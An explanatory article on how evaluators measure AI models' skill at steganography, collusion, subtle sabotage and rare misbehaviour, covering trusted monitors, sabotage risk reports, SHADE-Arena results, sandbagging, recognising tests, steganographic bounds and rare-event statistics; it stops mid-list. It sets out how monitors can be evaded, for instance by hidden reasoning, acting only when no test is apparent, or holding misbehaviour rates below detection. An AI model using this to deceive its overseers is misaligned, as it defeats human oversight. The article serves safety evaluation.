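# Steganography, collusion and subtle sabotage in AI models: what the measurements show

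## The four skills and why evaluators measure them

An AI model could use steganography, collusion or subtle sabotage to work against its users without their noticing. Steganography means hiding a message in ordinary-looking content so that observers do not notice it. Collusion means that several copies of a model, or a model and the model that checks it, work together against their overseers. Subtle sabotage covers flaws that a model deliberately puts in its work and bad acts that it commits too rarely for testers to see. AI companies and government institutes measure how good current models are at these things, mostly by telling a model to try and counting how often it succeeds without being caught. Evaluators run these tests to learn how well their safeguards would work against a malicious model, whether or not they believe the one they are testing is malicious.

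### The setting: one model works, another one checks

In the usual arrangement, an *untrusted model* does the useful work, such as writing code, running experiments and preparing data. For the test, evaluators assume that this capable model might be working against them. A *trusted monitor* reads its output and flags anything suspicious. The monitor is usually a weaker model that the evaluators believe is not scheming, which means pretending to cooperate while pursuing its own aims. Often the monitor also reads the untrusted model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. The untrusted model writes far more than people could read, so they review what the monitor flags and some of the rest.

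Oversight at real companies is patchier than this. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* of February 2026 describes how the company, which develops the Claude models, supervised its staff's use of Claude Opus 4.6. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, reviewed a sample of at least 10% of the prompts that most users sent through the company's coding tool, after the fact. A person had to review new code before it entered a shared codebase. A Claude model also reviewed the code but could not block it. The automatic monitors missed some internal uses altogether, and for outside customers Anthropic had no monitoring aimed at sabotage except voluntary user reports. The company also had not tested its automatic monitors from end to end.

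### Four skills

The first skill is hiding messages or reasoning in ordinary text. For example, a prisoner might write a letter home about the weather in which the first letters of the lines spell out a request that the censor doesn't notice. A model could use the same skill to pass a message to another copy of itself. It could also use it alone for *hidden reasoning*, which means working through a problem in text that appears to be about something else.

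Coordinating without communicating leaves no message to find. For example, two friends who lose each other in a railway station with dead phones might both walk to the big clock. The clock is a *focal point*, or Schelling point, an option that people pick independently because it stands out. Copies of one model share the same training, so they have a good deal in common that could help them pick the same option.

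Another skill is planting a flaw. A plumber who wants paid repair work later might leave one joint slightly loose. The job passes inspection, and if anyone finds the loose joint, it looks like an honest mistake. In software, the equivalent is a bug that a reviewer misses or takes for carelessness.

The last skill is misbehaving so rarely that testers don't see it. A cashier who pockets a banknote once in several hundred sales will look honest to an auditor who watches for an afternoon. This is harder for a model because its copies in separate conversations generally can't keep a shared count, as the cashier can. Each copy has to decide on its own whether to misbehave, and together they still have to misbehave at the right low rate.

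Each of these skills threatens a different check.

| Skill | Check it would defeat | What might still catch the model |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding messages or reasoning | Reading the chain of thought and the messages between copies | Review of what the model actually does |
| Coordinating without communicating | Watching the channels between copies; using one copy to grade another | Human spot checks; a monitor built on a different model |
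| Planting flaws | Code review by people and by the monitor | The chain of thought, if the plan appears there |
| Misbehaving very rarely | Testing before release | Monitoring during use, where there is any |

The right-hand column shows why one skill is seldom enough. A model that is good at planting bugs but writes down its plan first will be caught by a monitor that reads the plan. Anthropic saw this happen in tests described in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a system card is a developer's account of a model's tests, published at release). Given plenty of room to think, two earlier models mentioned the harmful task in their reasoning on nearly every attempt, and the monitor flagged it.

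But the fallbacks work only where they are applied, and some of them share a weakness. Anthropic was reassured that copies of Claude Opus 4.6 could reach each other only through plain-text channels that the company watches. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR, an outside nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, objected to the word "plain-text" because people cannot always interpret text they can read. A signal that works on one copy might also work on a monitor built from a similar model. METR therefore recommended using several different models for important reviews and raising the monitoring of the coding tool from 10% to nearly 100%.

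### The inability argument

Measurements of these skills matter because developers base safety cases on them. An *inability argument* is the claim that a model is safe to use because it lacks the skill to cause harm undetected. Anthropic (2025) published a pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4 to try out the kind of evidence and argument it expected to need for later models. Claim 3 of the four in the later report on Claude Opus 4.6 is an inability argument that the model is "very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from us".

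Claim 3 has a specific job. Before release, Anthropic ran an alignment assessment, a large battery of simulated scenarios, inspections of the model's internal workings and reviews of early real use. It found no sign of dangerous goals that the model pursued consistently. A model that was good enough at concealment would have produced the same clean result. Anthropic does not set its reasoning out as a syllogism, but it comes to this:

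1. A model with dangerous hidden goals would have to keep them out of sight through the whole assessment, across many tests and many monitored conversations.
2. That takes skill at concealment, and great reliability in using it.
3. When testers tell the model to act covertly, it usually fails.
4. A real hidden goal would not make it much better at this than an instruction does.
5. So if the model had such goals, the assessment would very probably have exposed them. It exposed none, and the model very probably has none.

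The main support for the third step is SHADE-Arena, a set of tests that pair an ordinary job with a *side task*, a harmful task that the model must complete unnoticed while it does the job. Claude Opus 4.6 completed the side task unnoticed 18% of the time when the monitor could read its reasoning. As further evidence, Anthropic noted that the model still got dates wrong, overlooked tools it had and deleted files by accident, mistakes that a flawless deceiver would not be expected to make.

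Whether 18% is reassuring depends on how often the model would have to succeed. If each attempt were independent, the model would succeed unnoticed five times in a row about once in 5,000 tries, and a goal that affects everything the model does would require many more than five successes. For a plan that needs only one covert act, 18% is not a small chance. Anthropic similarly concedes that its case is weaker for a model that takes on a dangerous goal only in a few unusual situations, since such a model has little to hide the rest of the time. It also admits that SHADE-Arena does not provide strong evidence and that, without human baselines, there is no clear threshold at which a score should cause alarm.

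METR recorded its agreement as "uncertain" on only one of the four claims, Claim 3, and judged that the evidence in that part of the report did not add up to strong support. It still agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. But in its review summary, METR (2026) wrote that it would have been less confident without the weeks of public use that had passed with no major incident. Those weeks are evidence of how the model had behaved, but they provide little evidence of its capabilities.

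Anthropic applies the same reasoning to newer models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, explains why the company tests for stealthy and rare misbehaviour. If a model did too well on these tests, Anthropic writes, "we would no longer be able to trust our current behavioral evidence about alignment". The company would also lose confidence in its monitoring. A high score would therefore remove the grounds for believing reassuring results elsewhere.

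In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low. It cited greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

### Why general capability does not settle the matter

These skills are too narrow for a developer to judge from a model's general ability whether it is safe. Claude Opus 4.6 made a piece of code run 427 times faster, in a test where a 300-fold gain represents 40 hours of expert work. Yet when Anthropic told the same model to perform a harmless, recognisable action in 1% of its answers to a coding task, without giving it any help, it performed the action in none of 4,000 samples, when about 40 would have been right. Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, also scored zero. In its written reasoning, it observed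 each time that 1% is very low, concluded that the answer was probably no, and went with no. That is a sensible guess for a single case, but making it in every sample produces a rate of zero instead of 1%.

A model that is better than another at one of these skills can be worse at a different one. When Anthropic ran both models through SHADE-Arena against the same monitor, Claude Mythos Preview completed side tasks unnoticed more often than Claude Opus 4.6, but Opus 4.6, the older model, was better at keeping a secret password under questioning. Nobody could have predicted either result from the other. An evaluator who wants to know whether a check works therefore has to measure the specific skill that would defeat it. A model with unremarkable scores on coding benchmarks could still have the one skill a monitor depends on it lacking.

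### Could and would

All the tests so far measure ability. In SHADE-Arena, the model is explicitly told to do both tasks without appearing suspicious, so a success shows that it can behave covertly when told to. *Propensity* is how often a model does something unasked. A model may be able to do something that it rarely or never does unasked.

Evaluators measure propensity differently, by seeing whether a model behaves badly when nobody has asked it to. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested whether models acting as research assistants in a simulated AI lab would sabotage safety research. It also separately studied the models' ability to tell a test from real use and their propensity to do so.

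Evaluators need to know a model's ability before they can interpret its record on propensity, because a good record is only informative if the model could not have faked it. A clean record is probably accurate if the model has poor covert skills. If those skills are strong, the model could be either well behaved or pretending to be, and evaluators cannot tell which from its behaviour alone.

A model's ability is easy to underestimate. A high score shows that the model has the skill, but a low score may mean that it lacks the skill, that it refused a task that looked harmful, or that the testers wrote a poor prompt. *Elicitation* is the effort to get a model to perform as well as it can, by prompting or training it.

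Anthropic ran into the last of these with Claude Opus 4.6. A test called Subversion Strategy was meant to measure whether the model could misbehave at a very low rate, but Anthropic had no confidence in the result because the model was clearly under-elicited. METR asked about the score and learned that it was low, but a low score from an under-elicited model is not very informative.

The effect of refusals is easier to check. Claude Mythos Preview declined some side tasks that involved weapons, stolen data or switching off monitoring, so Anthropic also tested a version without the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. That version did slightly worse. Prompts that reduced refusals did not improve stealth either, and no model that Anthropic tried got any of the refused tasks past the monitor, so refusals were not masking greater ability in this case.

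A more worrying possibility is that the model underperforms on purpose, which evaluators call *sandbagging*. A model that wanted to look harmless would have good reason to fail a test of covert skill, and for this reason the blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, recommended being "very skeptical" of future models that fail such tests. Anthropic grants that sandbagging is harder to rule out here than in mathematics or programming, where it has trained the model hard to do well. It still considers sandbagging unlikely, citing Claim 1, that its training methods rarely produce models with dangerous goals. This makes the argument partly circular, because Claim 3 should hold even if the model has bad intentions, but the scores behind it are the strongest evidence if the model has none.

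Evaluators can train a copy of the model specifically to succeed at covert tasks, which makes bad prompts or holding back less likely to affect the results. METR criticised the evidence on Claude Opus 4.6 for lacking this kind of elicitation. It was also concerned because, in its own preliminary tests, Claude Opus 4.5 and other recent models could apparently sometimes evade monitoring competently with their written reasoning switched off. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview's SHADE-Arena scores were probably close to the best that prompting could achieve, but it had not tried this kind of training.

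## What mathematics says about hidden messages

### The prisoners' problem

The mathematical study of steganography goes back to a puzzle that Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories posed in 1983. The police have arrested two accomplices and will hold them in cells far apart. The prisoners want to plan an escape, but they can write to each other only through a warden who reads every letter and expects them to hide a plan in it. The warden allows the letters because he hopes to fool one of the prisoners with a forgery. The prisoners accept his terms because they could not plan anything otherwise, but they insist on a way to check that a letter is genuine.

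Simmons's own solution hid the message in the check itself. As he later summarized in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, the prisoners could use part of the code that proves a letter genuine to carry a hidden message. They would lose some protection against forgery, but the open text would not change. Under reasonable conditions, detecting this channel would be about as hard for the warden as breaking the cipher behind the check.

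A trusted monitor corresponds to the warden, and the prisoners could be two copies of an untrusted model. In hidden reasoning, both prisoners are the same model at different moments, because the model reads its earlier text as it continues. In each case the scheme fails once the warden knows that there is a hidden message, even if he cannot read it. For example, a letter in cipher would put both prisoners in solitary confinement. The mathematics is therefore mostly about detecting hidden messages rather than deciphering them.

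### Cachin's definition

At a workshop in 1998, Christian Cachin proposed a measure of how well a message is hidden. *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (Cachin, 2000) gives the revised version. The warden reads a text and tries to tell whether the sender wrote normally or was hiding something. Each possibility has its own probability distribution, which assigns a probability to every text the sender might produce. The closer the two distributions are, the less the warden can learn from the text about whether the sender was hiding something.

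Cachin measures closeness by *relative entropy*. If P is the distribution of ordinary text and Q the distribution of text that carries a hidden message, then

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log [ P(x) / Q(x) ]

where the sum runs over every possible text x. In words, take a text, work out how many times likelier it is in ordinary writing than in message-carrying writing, take the logarithm of that ratio, and average the result over ordinary texts. The answer is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive if they differ. A scheme is *ε-secure* if D(P‖Q) is at most ε (epsilon), and perfectly secure if it is zero. Natural logarithms give the answer in nats and base-2 logarithms give it in bits, with one nat equal to about 1.44 bits. Cachin works in bits, but the figures below are in nats.

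For example, suppose innocent prisoners open their letters with "Dear" half the time and "Hello" the other half. The plotters' method of hiding messages leads them to write "Dear" 57% of the time, and their letters are otherwise no different. The relative entropy is then 0.5 · ln(0.50/0.57) + 0.5 · ln(0.50/0.43), which is about 0.01 nats. A warden who suspects every letter that begins with "Dear" will catch 57% of the plotters' letters and wrongly suspect 50% of the innocent ones, so he does only slightly better than if he tossed a coin.

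Keeping a message's contents secret does not hide the fact that there is a message. Cachin describes a scheme that hardly changes the text and reveals nothing about the hidden message to anyone without the key. But ordinary texts in his example always contain an even number of ones, while the scheme always produces an odd number, so the warden can detect the message by counting them. The relative entropy between ordinary texts and those the scheme produces is infinite.

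### What the definition means for a monitor

However sophisticated a monitor is, in the end it flags some texts and passes the rest. Call the set of texts it flags A. The monitor's detection rate is Q(A), the probability that a text with a hidden message falls in that set. Its false-alarm rate is P(A), the same probability for an ordinary text. The largest value that Q(A) − P(A) can take, over every possible choice of A, is the *total variation distance* between the distributions. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, states that this distance is never more than √(D/2), with D in nats. For an ε-secure scheme it follows that

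detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ √(ε/2)

With ε at 0.01, the right-hand side is √0.005, or about 7.1 percentage points. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary texts can therefore flag at most 8.1% of the texts that contain hidden messages. If 10 texts out of 10,000 contain one, the monitor will on average catch fewer than one of them and will send human reviewers about 100 ordinary texts.

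Pinsker's inequality overestimates how many hidden messages a monitor with few false alarms can catch. Cachin gives a tighter bound, which lowers the limit in this example from 8.1% to about 3.1%. A warden who must never accuse an innocent prisoner will miss at least a share e^(−ε) of the hidden messages, so with ε at 0.01 he can catch no more than 1% of them.

A monitor can detect hidden information more easily if it judges many messages from one sender together. *Capacity of Steganographic Channels* (2008), a paper on how much hidden information a channel can carry, uses the fact that the relative entropies of independent, identically distributed messages add up. A hundred messages at 0.01 nats each total 1 nat, which raises the limit on the gap between the monitor's detection rate and its false-alarm rate to √0.5, or about 71 percentage points.

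| Messages judged together | Total relative entropy (nats) | Highest possible lead of detections over false alarms | Highest possible detection rate with no false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 7.1 points | 1.0% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 22.4 points | 9.5% |
| 100 | 1 | 70.7 points | 63.2% |
| 200 | 2 | 100 points (no limit) | 86.5% |

Cachin's definition for repeated messages uses the average per message, so the batch of 100 still counts as 0.01-secure, even though the limit on the monitor is ten times higher than for a single message.

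All these figures are upper limits on a monitor's performance. To reach them, a monitor would have to know both distributions exactly and apply the best possible test, and even that may not be enough. With 100 letters from each prisoner, the best rule in the "Dear" example is to suspect anyone who uses the word 54 times or more. The warden then catches about 76% of the plotters and wrongly suspects about 24% of the innocent. The difference is 52 percentage points, well short of the limit of about 70. A warden who doesn't know how often innocent prisoners write "Dear" will do worse.

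The addition also assumes that the sender hides something in every message or in none, as in Cachin's model. If only a few of the 100 messages contain anything hidden, the others dilute the evidence and the limit is lower.

An ideal monitor will eventually detect a sender that hides information in every message, unless ε is exactly zero, meaning the scheme is perfectly secure. If the monitor fixes its false-alarm rate and keeps reading, the share of such senders it misses is eventually multiplied by about e^(−ε) with each message, a drop of roughly 1% per message in the example.

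### What the sender needs

The prisoners must share something the warden lacks. In Cachin's model this is a secret key, and the warden knows everything else about the scheme. A private convention would also work as long as the warden did not discover it.

The sender must also have a choice of what to write. A prisoner who may write only "I am well" cannot hide anything in it. According to *Capacity of Steganographic Channels*, a system that is perfectly secure in Cachin's sense can hide no more information per message than the entropy of the source, a measure of how unpredictable the ordinary text is. A sender that would normally choose among four phrasings with equal probability can hide at most two bits in the choice, enough to tell four messages apart. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) describes a system that approaches this maximum as the blocks of text get longer.

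The sender also generally needs to know what ordinary text looks like in order to imitate it, and the monitor needs to know in order to notice flaws in the imitation. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* removes this requirement for the sender when the source is simple, meaning that each piece of text depends only on a fixed number of earlier pieces. Cachin's model lets outside events such as the weather or the news change what counts as ordinary, provided that everyone knows about them. For a language model, the user's prompt would be such an event.

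Cachin conceded that assuming a fixed distribution of ordinary text made his model somewhat unrealistic. If prisoners ordinarily exchanged strings of random bits, an encrypted letter would be perfectly secure by his definition, but he observed that no warden would allow such letters. He kept the model because a formal model lets researchers prove statements about security, and he thought a study of human perception was less likely to produce such proofs.

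Cachin's warden also has unlimited time to calculate. *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) limits the warden's computing time. This warden may draw as many samples of ordinary text as his time allows, and may choose the messages that the sender hides. He must then decide whether he is seeing the scheme's output or ordinary text. His *advantage* is the difference between how often he answers "hidden" in the two cases, which is again the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. A scheme is secure if no warden within set limits on time and on requests to the sender has an advantage above ε. The distributions of the scheme's output and of ordinary text may be far apart in Cachin's sense, as long as the warden would need too long to find the difference.

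Hopper and colleagues state the need for unpredictability more strictly. No possible next block of text may have a probability of one half or more, whatever has come before. They also assume that the sender can draw fresh, independent samples of ordinary text from any point in the exchange. They call this assumption the weakest point of their constructions, since a human sender might not manage it and a real warden would exploit the failure. With a suitable public-key cipher, the prisoners would not have to agree on a secret beforehand.

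Their most general result is that secure steganography in this sense exists if and only if one-way functions do, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but most cryptographers believe they do, and modern encryption relies on them. A developer therefore cannot expect a theorem to rule out hidden messages in general, and has to ask whether a particular model can send them.

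### Which conditions a language model meets

A language model already meets several of these conditions. Prose can be worded in many ways, so a long answer has room for a hidden message, while a one-word answer has almost none. The sampling that Hopper and colleagues worried about is also easier for a model than for a person, because a model computes probabilities for each next piece of text and draws from them, and an operator can restart it from the same point as often as they like.

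The need for a shared secret is less of an obstacle for AI models than it was for the prisoners. A model that reasons in writing is both sender and receiver, so it doesn't have to agree on a secret with anyone else. We can only find out by experiment whether separate copies would settle on the same convention without communicating. A monitor built on the same model might also be able to decode the convention, which would then no longer be secret.

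Steganographic schemes are harder to carry out, because the proofs assume a sender that can calculate exactly with a key and control the probabilities of its own wording. A model would have to do this as it writes, and Claude Opus 4.6 could not keep even a simple action to 1% of its answers. In 2026, however, *Language Models can Learn High-Capacity Secure Steganography* showed that training can in principle bring a model close to the theoretical optimum for concealment. Only tests of the models now in use can show whether they hide their reasoning.

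The condition that fits models worst is that the distribution of ordinary text is known. This is mainly a problem for the monitor. A warden who inspects photographs can collect innocent ones and learn what they look like. To do the same for a model's reasoning, he would already have to know which samples were innocent, which is what he is trying to find out. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, describe this as circular. They add that normal reasoning varies a good deal between models and training methods, so samples from one model may be a poor guide to another.

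Without a reference distribution, nobody can calculate ε for a real model, so the bounds are true but can't be used to evaluate one. Researchers often ask another model instead whether a piece of reasoning looks suspicious or illegible. This check can miss a message hidden in normal prose or flag strange prose that is a harmless leftover of training. Anwar and colleagues reproduce a passage in which o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, used words in an unusual way, and they cannot tell whether it contains a hidden message or is such a leftover.

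### Measuring who can use the text

Anwar and colleagues propose to look at what a text enables its reader to do. Prisoners hide a plan because they want to carry it out, so sooner or later the message should affect how the receiver acts. Their test compares two readers. The *receiver* is the model that may know the code. The *sentinel* is a trusted model of similar ability that does not know it. An auditor gives both of them the same task, one with known right answers, and scores each of them with the text and without it. Then

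usable information = best score with the text − best score without it

steganographic gap = receiver's usable information − sentinel's usable information

A positive gap means that the text contains information the receiver can use more fully than the sentinel can. Dividing the gap by the receiver's usable information gives a normalised gap, which reaches its maximum of 1 when the text is useless to the sentinel.

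In one experiment, small models learned to track a series of coin flips in code words. One model's reasoning raised its own accuracy by 52 percentage points. A sentinel that could decode half the code words gained 37 points from the same text, which leaves a gap of 15 points, or 0.29 after normalisation. With a sentinel that could decode none of them, the normalised gap was 0.92.

Cachin's definition is a special case in which the task is to say whether a text hides a message, the receiver always knows, and the sentinel uses the best possible statistical test. The normalised gap then equals one minus the total variation distance, so an ε-secure scheme with ε at 0.01 has a gap of at least 0.93. The auditor can also choose other tasks, which do not require a reference distribution and can expose even a perfectly secure scheme, as long as the hidden message helps with the task.

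Because current models have only weak steganographic skills, Anwar and colleagues checked the measure with codes they planted themselves. When they enciphered a growing share of the words in a model's reasoning before showing it to the sentinel, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 to 1. They also trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on between 2,000 and 6,000 examples of enciphered reasoning, and the gap grew with the amount of training. Sentinels based on GPT-4.1 showed smaller gaps than those based on the newer GPT-5, possibly because the GPT-4.1 sentinels shared some tendencies with the receiver, or because GPT-5's stricter guardrails hindered it.

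The measure also gave a sensible result when any capable reader could use the signal. One model learned to summarise loan applications in a warmer or cooler tone depending on the applicant's nationality, which it was not supposed to mention. An untrained copy predicted the loan decision from the tone as accurately as the trained model did, about 88% of the time. There was therefore no positive gap, and the signal did not count as steganography under this definition.

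In a further test with six different codes in loan summaries, the receiver beat the sentinel by 27 to 52 percentage points on every code. An unfamiliar writing style had inflated the largest gap. When the sentinel rewrote the summaries in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose from 48% to 65%. These results are good evidence that the measure responds to a code when researchers know what to look for, but weaker evidence that an auditor would find a code a model developed on its own, because the auditor would not know which task to set.

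The size of the gap depends heavily on the task. Anwar and colleagues enciphered the words of some mathematical reasoning but left the numbers readable. They found almost no gap when the task was to give the right answer, but a large one when the task was to spot remarks about being under evaluation. Adding tasks to an audit never makes it easier to escape, but they also prove that for any finite list of tasks, some hidden message produces no gap on any of them and does produce one on a task outside the list.

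They also prove that a hidden message can be useless until the receiver learns some further fact, and that an audit without this fact will find no gap. The fact could be as simple as a sign that the model is now in real use. The measure will also miss a receiver that acts on the message only after the audit has ended.

Elicitation is also a problem here. The gap looks too large if the auditor fails to elicit the sentinel's full ability, and too small if the receiver deliberately underperforms. Anwar and colleagues argue that deliberate underperformance is harder in this test than in most, because a receiver that completely ignored its own reasoning would be conspicuous. To avoid notice, it would have to match the sentinel's score, which it may not know.

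If the sentinel understands ordinary text less well than the receiver does, the gap can be positive even when there is no hidden code. Anwar and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the comparison with several sentinels of different ability. If the gap persists with sentinels that understand ordinary text as well as the receiver does, a hidden code becomes the more likely explanation.

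## The arithmetic of rare misbehaviour

When a model misbehaves very rarely, most batches of tests contain no misbehaviour for even the best monitor to find, whereas a hidden message is at least present in the text that a monitor reads. Users have far more conversations with a model than its developer can test, so a bad act can be rare enough never to appear in the tests and still be almost certain to happen in use.

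### Absent from testing, near certain in use

Suppose that a model misbehaves with probability p in each conversation, independently of what it does in the others. Then

chance that n tests show nothing = (1 − p)^n

chance of at least one event in N uses = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose a model misbehaves once in 100,000 conversations on average. If its developer runs 10,000 tests, the chance that none of them shows misbehaviour is 0.99999^10,000, or about 90%. If users then hold 10 million conversations with it, the model will misbehave about 100 times, and the chance that it never does is negligible (about 4 in 10^44).

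This model behaves the same way everywhere. It can pass a test without recognising it because the developer's sample is a thousand times smaller than the users'. The same arithmetic applies to accidents. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that events developers never saw are likely to become prominent once the public uses a model.

If the model aims to misbehave 1 time in 100,000 but misjudges and does so 1 time in 10,000, the tests catch it about 63% of the time.

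| True rate | Chance that 10,000 tests catch it | Expected events in 10 million uses | Chance of at least one event in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.99% | 10,000 | practically 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 1,000 | practically 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 100 | practically 100% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 10 | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 63% |

A rate that is too low also fails, because the act may never happen. To have a 95% chance of passing the tests and a 95% chance of acting at least once in use, the model must keep its rate between about 1 in 3.3 million and 1 in 195,000. The highest workable rate is 17 times the lowest, but only about three times the lowest if the plan needs at least ten successes. The model therefore needs to be able to hold a low rate accurately, and developers test for this skill separately.

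### What a clean result proves

An evaluator doesn't know p, but she can use test results to put an upper limit on it. If n tests produce no events, the limit is the value of p at which that result would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 shows that p is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which is known as the *rule of three*. Drug researchers use it to put an upper limit on the rate of side effects that did not appear in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

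The 95% means that a model with a misbehaviour rate above 3/n would show at least one event in at least 95% of such test runs. The probability that this particular model is safe also depends on how likely it was to be dangerous, judged before the test.

In the worked example, 10,000 clean tests put the rate below 3 in 10,000. That limit is 30 times the true rate, and it would mean up to 3,000 expected events in 10 million uses. Lowering the limit to the true rate of 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 clean tests. To be 95% confident of less than one expected event in 10 million uses, the developer would need 30 million clean tests, three times the number of uses.

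Even these limits assume that the evaluator recognises every event. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked when they report zero events. If a monitor detects only half of a model's bad acts, the limit doubles to 6/n. Sabotage makes this problem worse, because a test counts as clean when the evaluator mistakes a planted bug for an honest error.

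The tests must also be independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability*, found that assuming independence can make assessments "extremely optimistic", using a nuclear plant's safety-protection system as their example. Suppose an evaluator produces 10,000 tests by varying the details of 50 scenarios. If the model's behaviour depends only on the scenario, she has just 50 independent tests, and the rule of three gives a limit of 6% instead of 0.03%.

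### When tests do not resemble use

The rule of three applies only to the kinds of situations that the tests cover. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, a talk on the work of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, described a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. If no test suggests that date, the measured rate of misbehaviour is zero, and more tests of the same kind will not change it.

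Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, uses the example of a self-driving car that its makers rarely test in snow. An owner in a snowy region drives in those conditions on nearly every trip. Srivastava calls the condition that changes the behaviour a trigger. Let ε be the share of tests that contain it, δ the larger share of uses that do, and L the extra harm per use when it is present. For any method of estimating harm from the outputs of m random tests, there is a case in which the average error is at least

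(δL/4) · (1 − ε)^m

The second factor is the chance that no test contains the trigger. If ε is 1 in 100,000 and m is 10,000, the error is at least 23% of δL, where δL is the total harm that the trigger adds on average. Until a test contains the trigger, a safe model and a dangerous one give the same answers, so no estimate based on them can be right for both.

If a model can recognise tests, its trigger for misbehaving can be the absence of any sign of testing. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) measured how visible those signs are by giving OpenAI's GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asking it which came from tests. It correctly identified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each kind of traditional test, and mistook 5.38% of real conversations for tests. The tests were often recognisable by their format, such as exam-style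 questions.

Suppose a model could sort its own conversations this well as they happened, and misbehaved in 1 in 1,000 of those it took to be real. At the lowest of the detection figures, it would misbehave in about 1 in 91,000 tests. It would have about a 90% chance of passing all 10,000 tests, like the model in the worked example, but would misbehave about 9,500 times in use instead of 100.

That calculation is a worst case, because the detector read finished transcripts and had been told to look for tests, whereas a model at work would have to consider the possibility unprompted. Across two groups of alignment tests, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples. But the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, cautions that a model's failure to mention a test is no evidence that it is unaware of being tested.

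There is some evidence that recognising a test changes behaviour, but the effects are much smaller than in that calculation. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where its reasoning showed suspicion of a test, and in 39% of the others. Two other open-weight models also acted unsafely less often when their reasoning showed suspicion. This is only a correlation, and the researchers saw no systematic influence on outcomes. In one episode, the model reasoned that refusing might be the correct behaviour in a simulated test, then poured the liquid as instructed.

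*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found that 24 of 37 open-weight models could tell tests from real use better than chance. Outright refusals fell by 5.8 percentage points when the researchers presented requests as hypothetical. They conclude that how well a model behaves in tests is an optimistic upper bound on how well it behaves in real use.

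Souly and colleagues point out that a test can still represent real use when the model suspects it is being tested, because some tasks would raise that suspicion in real use too. Suspicion is a problem when an artificial test environment causes it. To separate the two causes, they took tasks from their own institute's use of a coding tool and reran them in a test environment.

### More trials, real conversations and targeted checks

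The simplest remedy is to run more tests. With 300,000 tests instead of 10,000, the developer would have about a 95% chance of catching the model that misbehaves once in 100,000 runs. But this is expensive, and it doesn't help if the model recognises the tests or misbehaves only in situations they don't contain.

Evaluators can make tests harder to recognise by drawing them from real use. Williams and colleagues took conversations between users and an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 showed signs of believing it was being tested in these simulations at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. Its predicted rates of misbehaviour were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release.

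Williams and colleagues' largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 involved the model using its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times higher. They blame most of their largest errors on differences between the simulated and real environments. Overall, they found no evidence that their forecasts beat the assumption that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, although the forecasts did better on most of the behaviours whose rates changed substantially.

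Even realistic tests can miss rare failures if the sample is too small. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of missing it is about 90%, as in the worked example, because the sample is again a tenth of the size needed to expect one event.

They suggest sampling more heavily where misbehaviour is more likely and correcting for the bias afterwards. Evaluators can similarly concentrate on situations where a failure would do the most harm, such as those where the model could change its own monitoring. Suppose all the misbehaviour in the worked example falls within the most sensitive 1% of conversations. The rate there is 1 in 1,000, and 10,000 tests drawn only from that group would almost certainly catch at least one case. If the evaluator picks the wrong 1%, the tests will find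 none.

The evaluator can also keep checking after release, when the large number of conversations helps her. If she reviews a random 10% of the 10 million conversations and recognises misbehaviour when she sees it, the chance that she misses all 100 events is about 1 in 38,000. But by then some of the harm has been done. If an act needs to succeed only once, she has to find the problem before release or block the act as it happens.

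### Estimating rates too low to observe

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that a run of tests without a failure cannot distinguish a failure probability of 1 in 10 billion from one 10 billion times smaller. Several groups have therefore looked at how close a model comes to failing.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the chance that a given query produces the bad behaviour if someone asks it again and again. They call this the query's *elicitation probability*. A query that the model handled safely once may still have a small chance of going wrong, and the riskiest test queries show how the danger grows as users ask more questions. The method has four steps:

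1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log p).
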